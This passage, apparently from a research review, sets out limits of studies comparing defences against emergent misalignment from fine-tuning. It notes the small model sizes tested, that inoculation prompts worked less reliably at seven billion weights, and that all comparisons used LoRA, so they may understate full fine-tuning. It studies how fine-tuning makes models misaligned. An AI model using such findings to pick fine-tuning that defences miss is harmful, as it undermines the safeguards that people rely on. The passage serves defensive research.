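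The models in these comparisons are also small, with at most eight billion weights in Chen and colleagues' tests and nine billion in Entesari and Fazlyab's. Model size can change the ranking. Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation prompts worked well against emergent misalignment in a 32-billion-weight model, but much less reliably in a seven-billion-weight one.

Finally, all three comparisons of defences used LoRA. Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can do much more damage with the same data. A defence that is strong enough for LoRA may therefore be too weak for full fine-tuning.
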